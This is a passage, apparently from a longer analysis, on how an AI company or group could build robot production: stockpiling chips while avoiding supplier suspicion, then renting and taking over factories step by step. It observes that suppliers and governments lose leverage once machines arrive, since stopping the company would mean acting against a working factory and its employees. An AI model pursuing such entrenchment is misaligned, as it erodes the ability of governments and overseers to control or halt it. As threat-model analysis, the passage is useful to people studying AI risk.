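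A stockpile of chips could cover part of that time, since chips keep for years. If the group built 10,000 robots a year for five years and each robot needed 100 chips, it would need five million chips, which would weigh about five tonnes at a gram each. They would be easy to store but harder to buy in a shortage, because suppliers distrust sudden large orders. The group would also have to settle its designs years ahead.

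Renting production before owning it suits a company that buys openly and starts early. An AI company can buy machine tools and robots for a lawful factory, rent assembly lines while it learns, and take over production one stage at a time. Suppliers and governments have the most power over the company before the machines arrive. After that, a government that wanted to stop it would have to act against a working factory and the people who earn their living there.
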